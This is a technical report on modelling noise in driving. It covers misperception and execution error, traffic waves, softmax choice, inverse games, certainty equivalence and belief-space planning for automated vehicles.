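The car-following rule from earlier, $a^* = 0.2(g-20) + 0.6r$, shows why these causes are hard to separate. At a gap of 20 metres and equal speeds, the rule gives zero acceleration. Suppose the recording instead shows the car slowing at 0.4 m/s². Three explanations fit this value exactly. The driver may prefer a gap of 22 metres, may believe that the gap is only 18 metres, or may have pressed the brake by mistake.

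More data of the same kind don't always show whether a driver misjudges gaps or prefers larger ones. A driver who always sees gaps as 2 metres shorter than they are behaves the same as one who sees them correctly but wants 2 metres more. The difference matters when conditions change, because fog can alter what drivers see without altering the gap they want.

Random errors in perception and execution are easier to tell apart, at least in principle, because only perception errors have more effect where a small change in what the driver perceives greatly changes the chosen action. A wrong utility function produces similar deviations whenever the same situation recurs.

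The analyst's measurement errors make this harder. Suppose gaps vary with a standard deviation of 2 metres, speeds are equal, and the driver follows the rule perfectly. If the analyst measures each gap with a random error of standard deviation 1 metre and fits a line, the expected slope is 0.16 instead of 0.2. The driver then appears less responsive than they are and appears to have execution noise of 0.18 m/s². If instead the driver misjudges the gaps by the same random error and the analyst measures them exactly, the expected slope is correct and the apparent execution noise is 0.2 m/s².

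Recording pedal inputs would separate the car's mechanical errors from the driver's, but it would not show whether the driver misjudged a gap or pressed the pedal inaccurately. Driving simulators help researchers study perception errors because they store exactly what the screen displayed. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) uses simulator data in which each participant drove once normally and once while talking on a handheld phone. Recordings of real traffic rarely show whether a driver is distracted. However, people may take different risks in a simulator than on the road, and a driver on the phone may deliberately leave a longer gap, which is a change of preference rather than an error.

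### Does noise cause traffic waves?

The fitted model reproduced the waves on the 230-metre ring, and Dai, Shen and colleagues then removed its components one at a time. Without acceleration noise, waves no longer formed by themselves, but an existing wave persisted. Waves still occurred when all drivers had identical preferences.

Shen and colleagues chose their 314-metre ring to match an experiment by Shin-ichi Tadaki and colleagues. They averaged the preferences of the 22 fitted drivers, then varied them by about 5 per cent between individuals. Their acceleration noise of 0.1 m/s² per step adds up to a total error of about 0.14 m/s², because 70 per cent of each error carries over to the next step.

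Shen and colleagues lowered this figure to prevent simulated collisions, so it is not a measurement of human noise. Their drivers see the exact state, so any effect of misjudged gaps must also come from the noise in the cars' motion.

In each run, one car braked at 1 m/s² for up to six seconds near the start. Sustained waves appeared with 27 or more cars. Without this disturbance, the threshold rose to 28.

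Huang and Hu removed all noise and all differences between drivers, and stop-and-go waves still occurred. With 28 cars, the effect of one car braking died out when the ideal speed was 9 m/s, but when the ideal speed was 10 m/s it grew into a wave that did not fade.

At the average fitted ideal speed of 10.49 m/s, evenly spaced traffic is unstable between 0.090 and 0.134 cars per metre, or roughly 28 to 42 cars on this ring, so even a tiny disturbance grows. Waves can persist over a wider range, from 0.082 to 0.146 cars per metre, or roughly 26 to 46 cars. Near the edges of this wider range, both smooth flow and waves are stable, so a disturbance starts a wave only if it is large enough. This fits the simulations with noise, where 27 cars needed the braking car to start a wave and 28 did not, although the two studies used different time steps.

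Noise therefore triggers the waves in this model, because perfectly even traffic stays evenly spaced until something disturbs it. The waves last because of how drivers respond to one another at a given density. Huang and Hu point out that older car-following models behave similarly, so the result does not depend on adaptiveSeek alone. Since a single tap on the brakes can start the same wave, realistic waves are weak evidence that the noise level is realistic.

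### Misjudgements that last

The ring-road studies put the persistence into the execution error, which fades within a second or so. A driver's misjudgement of a gap may last much longer. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing proposed a car-following model in 2006 with delayed reactions and slowly varying errors in judging distance and speed. In the notation used here, such errors can take the form

$$\hat{g}_t = g_t\,e^{V w_t}, \qquad \hat{r}_t = r_t + \sigma_r\, g_t\, w'_t$$

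where $w_t$ and $w'_t$ are random quantities that drift slowly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The constants $V$ and $\sigma_r$ set the size of the errors, and both errors grow with the gap.

With $V = 0.05$ and $\sigma_r = 0.01$ per second, a typical error at a gap of 20 metres is 1 metre in distance and 0.2 m/s in relative speed. At 60 metres, the errors are three times as large.

Suppose a driver aims for a gap of 20 metres but overestimates distances by 5 per cent, so the true gap settles at about 19 metres. If the misjudgement takes 20 seconds to fade, the driver will seem to prefer 19 metres in an eight-second recording, and no analysis of that recording alone can correct that impression. Over several minutes, the gap would vary around 20 metres and reveal the error.

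Independent noise at each time step makes the acceleration jitter, but much of it averages out before it affects the gap to the car ahead. A model with only this kind of noise can therefore match the roughness of a driver's acceleration but fail to reproduce how often the driver spends half a minute too close to that car.

### Judging an approaching car

At crossings and merges, drivers often have to judge a car that is coming towards them or closing in from behind. Much of the available information is the growth of its image. A car of width $W$ at distance $d$ covers an angle of about $W/d$, and if it approaches at speed $v$, the angle grows at a rate of

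$$\dot{\theta} \approx \frac{W v}{d^2}$$

A common estimate is that people notice an object's image growing once its visual angle increases by at least 0.003 radians per second. At that threshold, a driver can tell from the image's growth that a 1.8-metre-wide car is approaching at 15 m/s once it is within about 95 metres. If the closing speed is only 3 m/s, the distance falls to 42 metres.

In the blocked-lane example, suppose car A is 30 metres behind car B at the same speed and brakes at 1 m/s² to let B in. After one second, the image of A in B's mirror is shrinking at only 0.002 radians per second, too slowly for B's driver to notice. The rate reaches the threshold after about 1.5 seconds of braking. By then, B's driver may have decided that A won't yield.

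Some models of such decisions describe a driver who gathers noisy evidence over time. Let $T_t$ be the time until an oncoming car arrives and $T_c$ the shortest time that the driver considers sufficient to cross. The evidence in favour of going changes as

$$E_{t+1} = E_t + k\,(T_t - T_c)\,\Delta t + \xi_t$$

where $k$ is a constant, $\Delta t$ is the time step and $\xi_t$ is random perception noise. The driver goes when $E$ reaches an upper limit and waits when it reaches a lower one. Decisions are slow and inconsistent when $T_t$ is close to $T_c$, and quick and reliable when it is far from it.

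Such a model predicts what a driver chooses and how long the driver hesitates, so researchers can fit it to both. Unlike a fixed error $\varepsilon^s$, it also accounts for the fact that watching for longer improves the driver's judgement but gives the oncoming car time to get closer.

### Random choices instead of random execution

Many driving models place the randomness in the choice. In the softmax rule, a driver picks action $a$ with probability

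$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\lambda u(b)}}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, all actions are equally likely. As $\lambda$ grows, the driver picks the best action more and more reliably.

Softmax can produce the same spread of actions as execution noise. Near the best action, utility is often close to $u(a^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,(a-a^*)^2$, where $c$ measures how quickly utility falls on either side. If many closely spaced actions are available, softmax gives a normal distribution around $a^*$ with variance $1/(\lambda c)$. With $\lambda = 25$ and $c = 1$, the standard deviation is 0.2 m/s², and an observer of a single traffic situation could not distinguish this variation from an execution error of the same size.

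The two differ once the situation changes. Close behind another car, a wrong acceleration has worse consequences, so $c$ may rise from 1 to 25. The softmax spread then falls to 0.04 m/s², while the execution error stays at 0.2 m/s². Greater precision in danger is plausible for a driver who pays more attention, but not for weak brakes or a slipping foot. A safety study that uses softmax to represent execution error would probably understate how often close calls become collisions.

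Softmax can also produce a different manoeuvre. In a quantal response equilibrium, all drivers choose by softmax and correctly allow for the randomness of the others. In the merging table at the start of this report, setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves stable equilibria near both of the original ones. In one of them, A almost always yields and B merges 95 per cent of the time. With $\lambda = 0.2$, only one equilibrium remains, in which A yields 62 per cent of the time and B merges 38 per cent of the time. Both drivers then insist on going first in about 15 per cent of encounters. Small execution errors wouldn't cause these conflicts, because neither driver would have chosen the wrong manoeuvre.

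$\lambda$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utility function. Doubling every utility and halving $\lambda$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a low fitted $\lambda$ may mean that a driver is erratic or that the stakes are small.

The ring-road studies use softmax weights only to smooth the choice among the 41 possible accelerations. Dai, Shen and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a mathematical aid and model the noise separately.

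### Learning what other drivers want from noisy observations

Calibrating adaptiveSeek is relatively easy because each driver's choice depends only on the perceived traffic. In a full game, each driver's plan depends on everyone else's, so the analyst has to infer all the drivers' objectives together. Researchers call this an inverse game.

Early methods chose the cost functions that brought the recorded actions closest to satisfying the mathematical conditions for an equilibrium. According to *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (2024), these methods needed complete records of states and actions. An analyst who had only noisy position data first had to estimate speeds and accelerations, and any errors in those estimates carried over into the inferred cost functions.

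Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, estimate everything at once:

$$\max_{\theta,\,s,\,a}\; p(y \mid s, a) \quad \text{such that } (s,a) \text{ is an equilibrium for the costs } \theta$$

Here $y$ stands for the observations and $\theta$ for the unknown cost weights. With normally distributed measurement noise, the method searches for the equilibrium trajectory closest to the observations. The equilibrium conditions help fill in what the sensor missed. For example, if a car's position is uncertain but its path makes sense only if the driver was braking for someone, the method can use that information. In simulated traffic, the method recovered the costs more accurately than earlier methods.

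The method also needs limits on the weights. If they were all zero, every trajectory would be equally good for every driver, and any recording would count as an equilibrium. Peters and colleagues therefore require the weights in their worked example to stay above a positive minimum and add up to 1.

In this model, only the observer's measurements are noisy. The drivers know the true starting state, and they plan and execute exactly. If a real driver brakes late after misjudging a gap, the method can only attribute this to measurement error or to a weaker preference for keeping distance. An automated car that wrongly infers a weaker preference may treat an inattentive driver as an aggressive one.

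Other work relaxes different assumptions. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Tomlin, Peters and colleagues, 2023) infers costs for feedback equilibria instead of open-loop ones. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) deals with observations that fit many goals equally well. At a simulated intersection, methods that return a single best estimate sometimes assigned the other driver an essentially arbitrary goal and produced unsafe decisions. Keeping a probability for each possible goal increased the distance between vehicles and lowered the automated vehicle's costs.

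Günther, Thömmes et al. (2025), in *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games*, estimate the noise level as well as the players' costs. They first estimate how strongly each player responds to the state, then find costs that would explain these responses, and finally attribute the unexplained motion to process noise. In a simulated two-player game with 20 recorded runs, the variance of the reconstructed motion was off by 11 per cent with 20 time steps per run and by about 1.7 per cent with 100. Using all 500 steps barely improved on this, so a better estimate of the noise would require more runs.

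The simulated players respond exactly to the true state. Real drivers' recorded actions would scatter around any fitted response, partly because of misperception, and the method has no term for that scatter.

### A calibrated game without a noise term

Khakpour and colleagues include no random noise in the game they fitted to real intersection traffic. They model misperception only as a delay, with a median of 1.31 seconds among the vehicles that had someone to react to. They calibrate the model by minimising the distance between simulated and recorded positions. The remaining error averages 1.00 metre and does not affect the simulated driving.

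This remaining error is strongly correlated over time, with a typical correlation of 0.96 between positions a tenth of a second apart. If the correlation fades steadily at that rate, the 79 positions in a typical 7.9-second recording give only about as much information about the average error as two or three independent ones. Khakpour and colleagues therefore compare whole models with and without each mechanism instead of using the usual significance tests for individual parameters. The correlation alone doesn't show that drivers make lasting misjudgements, because any error in speed accumulates in the position.

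Adding the delay reduced the average error only from 0.93 to 0.88 metres on the vehicles used for fitting, and an extra adjustable parameter usually improves such a fit. Khakpour and colleagues think the delay failed to help with new vehicles because delays differ between drivers, so a group average helps little. The fitted delay may also partly reflect other errors, such as a slow misjudgement of the gap. For half of the drivers they checked, changing the delay barely affected the fit.

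Differences between drivers can also be mistaken for noise. When every simulated vehicle had the average parameters of its group, average speeds varied only 81 per cent as much as in the recordings. Giving each vehicle the complete parameters of one randomly chosen fitted driver raised this to 92 per cent, with no random errors added.

As on the ring road, some parameters that the recordings could not determine had a large effect on safety. The weight that drivers place on avoiding predicted conflicts hardly affected the fit, because the recorded vehicles rarely came close to one another. In simulations of much tighter encounters, raising this weight tenfold reduced the share ending in a collision from 43 to 12 per cent. Adjusting the steering weight and adding a stiffer barrier against contact reduced the collision share to zero in 93 scenarios. The drivers in those scenarios saw one another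 without delay and executed every action exactly, so the result does not account for the errors that would be most dangerous in such close encounters.

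## Can a planner treat its estimate as the truth?

In the Kalman filter example near the start of this report, car A estimated the gap to car B at 22.4 metres, with a variance of 0.8. The simplest planner uses 22.4 as the gap and discards the variance. Control theorists call this shortcut certainty equivalence. If $V$ is the value of a plan and $\varepsilon$ stands for all the errors and disturbances, the planner replaces the average value with the value at the average error:

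$$E[V(\cdot,\varepsilon)] \approx V(\cdot, E[\varepsilon])$$

The dot stands for everything else that affects the value, such as the chosen action. Errors that average to zero then vanish from the calculation. Dai and colleagues describe their noise-free game as this kind of approximation.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 8* (2015) describes the usual procedure. At each step, the controller fixes every future disturbance at a typical value, solves the resulting noise-free problem and applies the first action. If it doesn't know the state, it uses an estimate. A milder version keeps part of the randomness. For example, a driving planner could treat its estimate of the current traffic as exact but still allow for the chance that the car ahead brakes suddenly.

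### When the shortcut is exact

A planner can treat its estimate as the truth without losing performance if the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic, the noise is additive and normally distributed, and there is only one decision-maker. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* traces this result to work by Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957.

A single correction shows why. Suppose a car is off its desired position by $x$, and a correction $u$ and a disturbance $w$ bring the offset to $x+u+w$ at the next step. Each step costs $x^2 + 0.1u^2$, and the next offset will cost $p$ times its square from then on. The filter's estimate $\hat{x}$ has an error with mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2$, and $w$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$. The part of the expected cost that involves the correction is

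$$0.1u^2 + p\,E\big[(x+u+w)^2\big] = 0.1u^2 + p(\hat{x}+u)^2 + p(\sigma_e^2+\sigma_w^2)$$

The noise appears only in the last term, which doesn't contain $u$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u = -\frac{p}{0.1+p}\,\hat{x}$$

which is also the best correction if $\hat{x}$ is exact and $w$ is zero. Additive execution error makes no difference, because it can count as part of $w$.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) derives the same gain for a noise-free system in which the next state is the current state plus the action. It also gives a rule for computing $p$ backwards from the last step. With the costs used here, the rule is $p_t = 1 + 0.1p_{t+1}/(0.1+p_{t+1})$. Over a long run, $p$ settles at 1.09 and the gain at 0.92.

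A correction could also matter by making later estimates better or worse, but here it doesn't. The filter knows $u$ and adds it to the estimate, while the car's movement adds it to the true offset, so $u$ cancels out of the error. MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 6* (2015) states this as a lemma for linear systems in general. If the sensor's variance is $\sigma_v^2$, the next estimate has the error variance

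$$\frac{(\sigma_e^2+\sigma_w^2)\,\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_e^2+\sigma_w^2+\sigma_v^2}$$

which doesn't contain $u$ either.

Noise still makes the outcome worse. With $\sigma_w^2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma_v^2 = 1$, the average cost per step is 1.05. A perfect sensor would reduce it to 0.55 and leave the gain at 0.92. Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009) splits the cost the same way, into the cost of controlling a known state and the extra cost of having to estimate it.

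Engineers can therefore design the filter without knowing the costs, and the controller without knowing the noise, which is called the separation principle. Derpich and Yüksel (2022) note in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* that it also holds in linear-quadratic problems whose noise isn't normally distributed. With such noise, the controller needs the average of $x$ given all the readings, which can be very hard to compute. The usual substitute is the Kalman estimate, which according to MIT OpenCourseWare gives the best controller among those that respond linearly to the data.

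The full proof is harder than this sketch suggests because a nonlinear controller can give the state a non-normal distribution even if all the noise is normal. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) criticises early treatments for overlooking this.

### A raw reading is not an estimate

The result applies to $\hat{x}$, the average of $x$ given the readings, but not to a single raw reading, even from an unbiased sensor.

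Suppose gaps in a stretch of traffic average 20 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres. In fog, the sensor's error also has a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the sensor reads 24 metres. Long readings are partly due to long gaps and partly due to errors in that direction. If both distributions are normal, the expected gap is

$$E[g \mid \hat{g}] = 20 + \frac{2^2}{2^2+2^2}(24-20) = 22 \text{ metres}$$

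Statisticians call this shrinkage towards the prior, where the prior is the planner's information about gaps before the reading. At equal speeds, the car-following rule $a^* = 0.2(g-20)$ gives an acceleration of 0.8 m/s² for the raw reading and 0.4 m/s² for the expected gap. If the loss is the squared difference between the chosen acceleration and the one that suits the true gap, 0.4 m/s² is the best choice.

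The mistake is worse for a driver looking for a chance to merge. In this traffic, if a driver accepts only gaps measured at 24 metres or more, the accepted gaps will measure 25.3 metres on average, but their true average will be only 22.6 metres. This happens even with an unbiased sensor, because a gap is more likely to meet the 24-metre threshold when the sensor overestimates it.

A Kalman filter already applies this shrinkage, using its own prediction as the prior. In the repeated-correction example, applying the gain of 0.92 to raw readings instead of filtered estimates raises the average cost from 1.05 to 1.55.

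Dai and colleagues set $\hat{s} = s + \varepsilon^s$ and then maximise $\tilde{u}(a,\hat{s})$. If $\varepsilon^s$ is independent of the true state, $\hat{s}$ is a raw reading, and the equations describe a driver who treats each reading as the truth. That may suit a model of a hurried human, but an automated planner should maximise the expected utility given the reading, $E[\tilde{u}(a,s)\mid\hat{s}]$. If $\hat{s}$ is instead a filtered estimate, its error depends on the true state, because filtering tends to make long gaps look too short and short gaps look too long. A simulation that draws the error independently of $s$ would leave out this dependence.

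### Why driving breaks the conditions

A driving game has several decision-makers, and separation can fail when they hold private estimates, even if the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. The other conditions for separation fail for a single car too.

Brakes have limits, for instance. A car at 20 m/s needs about 51 metres to stop on the wet road in the earlier table. Suppose its planner estimates that a stationary lorry is 55 metres away, with a standard deviation of 4 metres. If that estimate is exact, the car has 4 metres to spare. But the possible error leaves a 16 per cent chance that the car can't stop in time, and no later correction can make up the difference. Haimovich, Pérez and Goodwin accordingly treat certainty-equivalent control as suboptimal when inputs have limits, even for linear systems with normally distributed disturbances.

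A quadratic cost doesn't capture the harm of a collision either. It penalises a gap that is 2 metres too long as much as one that is 2 metres too short, but only the short one can end in a crash.

In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) derive a general limit on how much a planner can lose by applying the best policy for a known state to an estimate of the state. For a single decision, the loss is at most $2L\eta$, where $\eta$ is the expected size of the estimation error and $L$ is the most that the cost can change per metre of error. Each further step adds more terms to this limit.

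The bound is useful if errors are small compared with the distance over which the cost changes. For example, suppose a collision penalty has a maximum of 1 and changes by at most 1 per metre. If the estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, $\eta$ is 0.08 metres and the loss is at most 0.16. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum penalty. If the cost jumps on contact, both $L$ and the bound are infinite.

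The result also fails when the noise depends on the action, which is why multiplicative execution noise lowered the best gain from 0.92 to 0.75 in the earlier example.

### When it pays to get a better look

A car's actions can change how accurately its sensors measure its surroundings. In the earlier camera example, a one-pixel mistake meant an error of 2.4 metres at 60 metres but only 0.6 metres at 30, so driving closer improves the estimate. Control theorists call this a dual effect because the action both moves the system and changes how uncertain later estimates of its state will be.

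In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse published a theorem about linear systems with quadratic costs and any kind of sensor. It stated that certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel found that the "only if" half is wrong. The absence of a dual effect does guarantee certainty equivalence, but certainty equivalence can also hold when there is a dual effect.

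The counterexample has a sensor that gives no reading at first and later gives only the sign of the state. The expected state is zero, so the certainty-equivalent action is to do nothing. Doing nothing also happens to make the later reading as informative as possible, so controlling the state and learning about it don't conflict here, though they may in driving.

Suppose car A is waiting to cross a road that a parked van partly hides, and there is a 10 per cent chance that another car is coming. Crossing is worth 1 if the road is clear and −20 if it isn't, and waiting is worth 0. If the planner treats the most probable state as the truth, it assumes the road is clear and crosses, although the expected value of crossing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. A planner that averages over both possibilities waits. Creeping forward for a better view might reveal the whole road, at a penalty of 0.2. The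 car could then cross only if the road is clear, for an expected value of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

Bozkurt and colleagues point out that a certainty-equivalent policy never chooses an action whose only benefit is to reveal the state, because it already treats its estimate as the true state. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (Kreidl, 2025) works through small problems in which the best strategy balances sensing and acting, such as deciding whether to run a diagnosis before repairing a machine. A driving planner can likewise find the creeping manoeuvre by planning over beliefs instead of single states.

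### Can a risk premium replace the noise?

Dai and colleagues give a second argument for leaving noise out of the game. Their utility function penalises closeness before any contact, and they write that with this risk premium "the precise form of uncertainties become less critical". This claim can be checked exactly for an exponential penalty.

Let the penalty for a gap $d$ be $e^{-d/\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the distance over which it falls to 37 per cent of its value. Suppose the planner estimates the gap as $d$ and the true gap is $d+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. To average the penalty, multiply it by the normal density and complete the square in the exponent:

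$$-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{(\varepsilon+\sigma^2/\delta)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\delta^2}$$

The first term on the right is a normal curve with a shifted centre, so it integrates to the same total as the original curve. The second term is a constant. The expected penalty is therefore

$$E\big[e^{-(d+\varepsilon)/\delta}\big] = e^{-d/\delta}\,e^{\sigma^2/(2\delta^2)} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d-\sigma^2/(2\delta)}{\delta}\right)$$

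The average penalty with noise equals the penalty without noise at a gap shorter by $\sigma^2/(2\delta)$. If $\sigma$ and $\delta$ are both 1 metre, the difference is 0.5 metres. Noise raises the average because shortening the gap increases the penalty more than lengthening it by the same amount reduces it. With the same $\delta$, the penalty at a gap of 3 metres is 0.050, but the average of the penalties at 2 and 4 metres is 0.077.

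The claim is therefore correct when the noise has a known, fixed size. A modeller can start the penalty half a metre earlier, or multiply its weight by $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, and a planner that ignores the noise will make the same choices as one that averages over the errors.

However, the adjustment grows with the square of the noise. Suppose a driver balances this penalty against a second penalty that is fixed per metre of gap. If the driver ignores noise with $\sigma = 1$ metre, the gap is 0.5 metres too short, and the expected loss equals the second penalty for 0.15 metres of gap. With $\sigma = 2$ metres, the gap is 2 metres too short, and the expected loss equals the second penalty for 4.4 metres.

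The noise also grows within a single plan, because a speed error makes the predicted gap less certain at later times. The table uses the errors from the car-following example, 0.5 metres in the gap and 0.3 m/s in relative speed. It assumes that these errors are independent and that $\delta$ is 1 metre.

| | Gap error now | Adjustment now | Gap error in 3 seconds | Adjustment in 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
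| Original errors | 0.5 m | 0.13 m | 1.03 m | 0.53 m |
| Both errors doubled | 1.0 m | 0.50 m | 2.06 m | 2.12 m |

No single adjustment fits all four cases. One that is right for a forecast 3 seconds ahead with the original errors is too cautious for the present moment and far too weak for the same forecast when the errors double.

The exponential penalty keeps growing if the cars overlap, a weakness that a fixed penalty for a crash avoids. With normal errors, the probability of contact at an estimated gap of 3 metres is 0.13 per cent for $\sigma = 1$ metre and 6.7 per cent for $\sigma = 2$ metres. A premium set to match the probability at $\sigma = 1$ metre would understate the danger about fiftyfold if $\sigma$ were 2 metres.

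The penalty that Dai and colleagues actually use levels off at short distances. For one car directly behind another, it reaches half its maximum when the cars' centres are 10 metres apart, and further out it fades with a decay length of $\delta = 2$ metres. At 16 metres, noise with a standard deviation of 2 metres raises the expected penalty from 0.047 to 0.069, as if the cars were 0.8 metres closer. The same noise changes nothing at 10 metres, and at 7 metres it lowers the expected penalty from 0.82 to 0.78. To reproduce these effects, a modeller would have to make the curve less steep as well as shift it.

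Dai and colleagues chose these parameters by hand and acknowledge that some may depend on speed, weather and lighting. Their claim holds if the planner adjusts the premium as those conditions change. That adjustment requires an estimate of $\sigma$, so the planner can no longer discard the variance its filter computes.

### What planners from 2025 assume

Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz (2025), in *HyPlan*, treat driving as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner has to act without seeing the whole state. A POMDP can include sensor noise, but they state that they assume none. The car knows its own state and the position of every other road user that isn't hidden from view exactly. It doesn't observe the other road users' speeds, headings or goals.

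Two exact positions are enough to calculate a pedestrian's average speed, which makes the remaining problem much easier. If each position had an independent error of 0.25 metres and the readings were half a second apart, the calculated speed would have an error of 0.7 m/s, about half of normal walking speed. Pfaffmann and colleagues tested HyPlan on a benchmark of about 23,000 simulated scenes with crossing pedestrians, some of them hidden by parked cars. These tests are relevant to hidden pedestrians, but not to errors in the measured positions of visible ones.

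Huang and colleagues list sensing noise among the sources of uncertainty in driving and criticise many game-theoretic planners for neglecting uncertainty. Their own game includes only uncertainty about drivers' intentions. They assume that all drivers can observe the same past movements and therefore assign the same probabilities to one another's intentions. Drivers with separate, noisy sensors might assign different probabilities. They also cite an earlier planner for motorway merging that does address sensing noise.

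*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a game with a neural network that predicts several possible paths for each nearby vehicle. Its planner, BIBeR, repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of these paths, favouring those that suit each driver given what the others are likely to do. BIBeR scored 11 per cent higher than earlier planners on lane-change tests that require a lot of interaction.

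BIBeR also compares its adjusted predictions and the network's original ones with what each vehicle does, and turns the result into a confidence value between 0 and 1. The higher the confidence, the more the game adjusts the original predictions and the more assertively the car drives. The method takes the observed positions as given and does not model their errors.

Suppose the game predicts that a vehicle will be at 10 metres, the network predicts 11, and the vehicle is really at 10.2. If both predictions start out equally credible and the comparison uses a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, confidence in the game rises to 0.77. If perception wrongly places the vehicle at 10.7 metres, confidence falls to 0.31, and the car becomes more cautious than it needs to be. If a vehicle at 10.7 metres instead appears to be at 10.2, the car becomes too assertive. If the comparison also accounted for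 a perception error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the two confidence values would be closer together, at 0.65 and 0.40.

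## How can a planner reason about noise that all drivers share knowledge of?

HyPlan, BIBeR and the game by Huang and colleagues all treat measured positions as exact. A planner that keeps the variance of its position estimates has to plan over beliefs, and in a game it also has to predict what the other drivers will believe. *Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) makes this manageable by assuming that all drivers know what sensors the others have and how noisy those sensors are.

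### A game played over beliefs

The model puts noise inside both the motion and the measurement:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, m_t), \qquad z_t = h(s_t, n_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the sensor reading, and $m_t$ and $n_t$ are independent standard normal draws that $f$ and $h$ can scale. This lets $m_t$ represent a gust or an execution error, including one that grows with the command. Similarly, $h$ can make readings noisier in some places than in others.

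After each action and reading, Bayes' rule updates the belief $b$:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto p(z_{t+1} \mid s') \int p(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)\, ds$$

The integral updates the old belief to account for the noisy motion. The factor in front of it then gives more weight to the states that make the new reading likely.

Each driver $i$ wants to minimise an expected cost over the next $l$ steps:

$$J_i = E\Big[c_i^{\text{end}}(b_l) + \sum_{t=0}^{l-1} c_i(b_t, a_t)\Big]$$

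The average covers all the readings the drivers have yet to take. A Nash equilibrium is now a set of rules that turn beliefs into actions, such that no driver $i$ can lower $J_i$ by changing only their own rules.

The cost depends on the belief, so it can penalise uncertainty directly. *Partial Belief Space Planning for Scaling Stochastic Dynamic Games* (Vakil, Coffey and Pierson, 2024), which builds on this method, adds a penalty proportional to $\det(\Sigma_{xy})$, where $\Sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance matrix of a vehicle's position. The determinant increases with the area of the region where the vehicle probably is. It can be a poor guide on a road, because a car located to within 0.1 metres sideways and 5 metres lengthways gets the same penalty as one located to within 0.5 metres sideways and 1 metre lengthways.

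### Why the noise has to vary from place to place

Suppose car A's estimate of the gap to car B will have a variance of 4 before the next reading. Car A is behind a lorry that throws up spray, where its sensor noise has a variance of 12. The next lane is clear, and the noise variance there is 1. By the Kalman formulas, the estimate's variance after the reading would be 3 behind the lorry and 0.8 in the clear lane.

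If the penalty is 0.2 per unit of variance and 0.3 for changing lanes, the total is 0.60 for staying and 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.46 for moving, so A should move. A deterministic game has no variance, so the penalty would be 0 for staying and 0.3 for moving, and A would stay behind the lorry.

If the sensor had a variance of 1 in both lanes, the cost would be 0.16 for staying and 0.46 for moving, so both planners would choose to stay. Planning over beliefs makes the car gather information here only because of the dual effect described earlier, in which the noise depends on where the car is.

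In a game, A can also affect how well B sees. Suppose the clear lane has room for only one car, and B keeps a safety margin of two standard deviations. B's margin is 1.8 metres in the clear lane, where the variance is 0.8, and 3.5 metres outside it, where the variance is 3. By taking the clear lane, A improves its own view and makes B stay another 1.7 metres back.

A racing driver would value that, but on a public road the same reasoning would lead a planner whose objective ignores other drivers to push a human driver into the spray. The designer would have to add a penalty for making other people's view worse.

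### Computing an equilibrium

An arbitrary belief over positions and speeds has infinitely many degrees of freedom. Schwarting and colleagues restrict beliefs to normal distributions, each with a mean $\hat{s}$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and update them with an extended Kalman filter. This version of the filter replaces curved functions with straight-line approximations around the current estimate. The covariance changes as follows:

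$$\Gamma = A\Sigma_t A^\top + MM^\top$$

$$K = \Gamma H^\top (H\Gamma H^\top + NN^\top)^{-1}, \qquad \Sigma_{t+1} = \Gamma - KH\Gamma$$

The matrices $A$ and $H$ are the derivatives of the motion and the measurement with respect to the state, and $M$ and $N$ are their derivatives with respect to the noise. $\Gamma$ is the covariance before the measurement arrives.

These formulas don't contain the reading, so a planner can calculate before a manoeuvre how uncertain it will be afterwards. It can't calculate what its estimate will be, so it treats the future mean as random, with covariance $KH\Gamma$. In the Kalman filter example near the start of this report, a planner would expect the radar reading to reduce its variance from 4 to 0.8 and to move its estimate by a random amount with a variance of 3.2.

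The algorithm starts from a guess at everybody's actions, such as the previous solution. It carries the belief forward under those actions and then works backwards from the last step. At each step, it approximates every driver's remaining cost by a quadratic function of small changes in the belief, $\delta b$, and in the actions, $\delta a$. Each driver's best change is where the slope of that driver's own cost is zero. Stacking these conditions for all the drivers gives a set of linear equations:

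$$\hat{Q}_{aa}\,\delta a + \hat{Q}_{ab}\,\delta b + \hat{Q}_a = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta a = j + F\,\delta b$$

with $j = -\hat{Q}_{aa}^{-1}\hat{Q}_a$ and $F = -\hat{Q}_{aa}^{-1}\hat{Q}_{ab}$.

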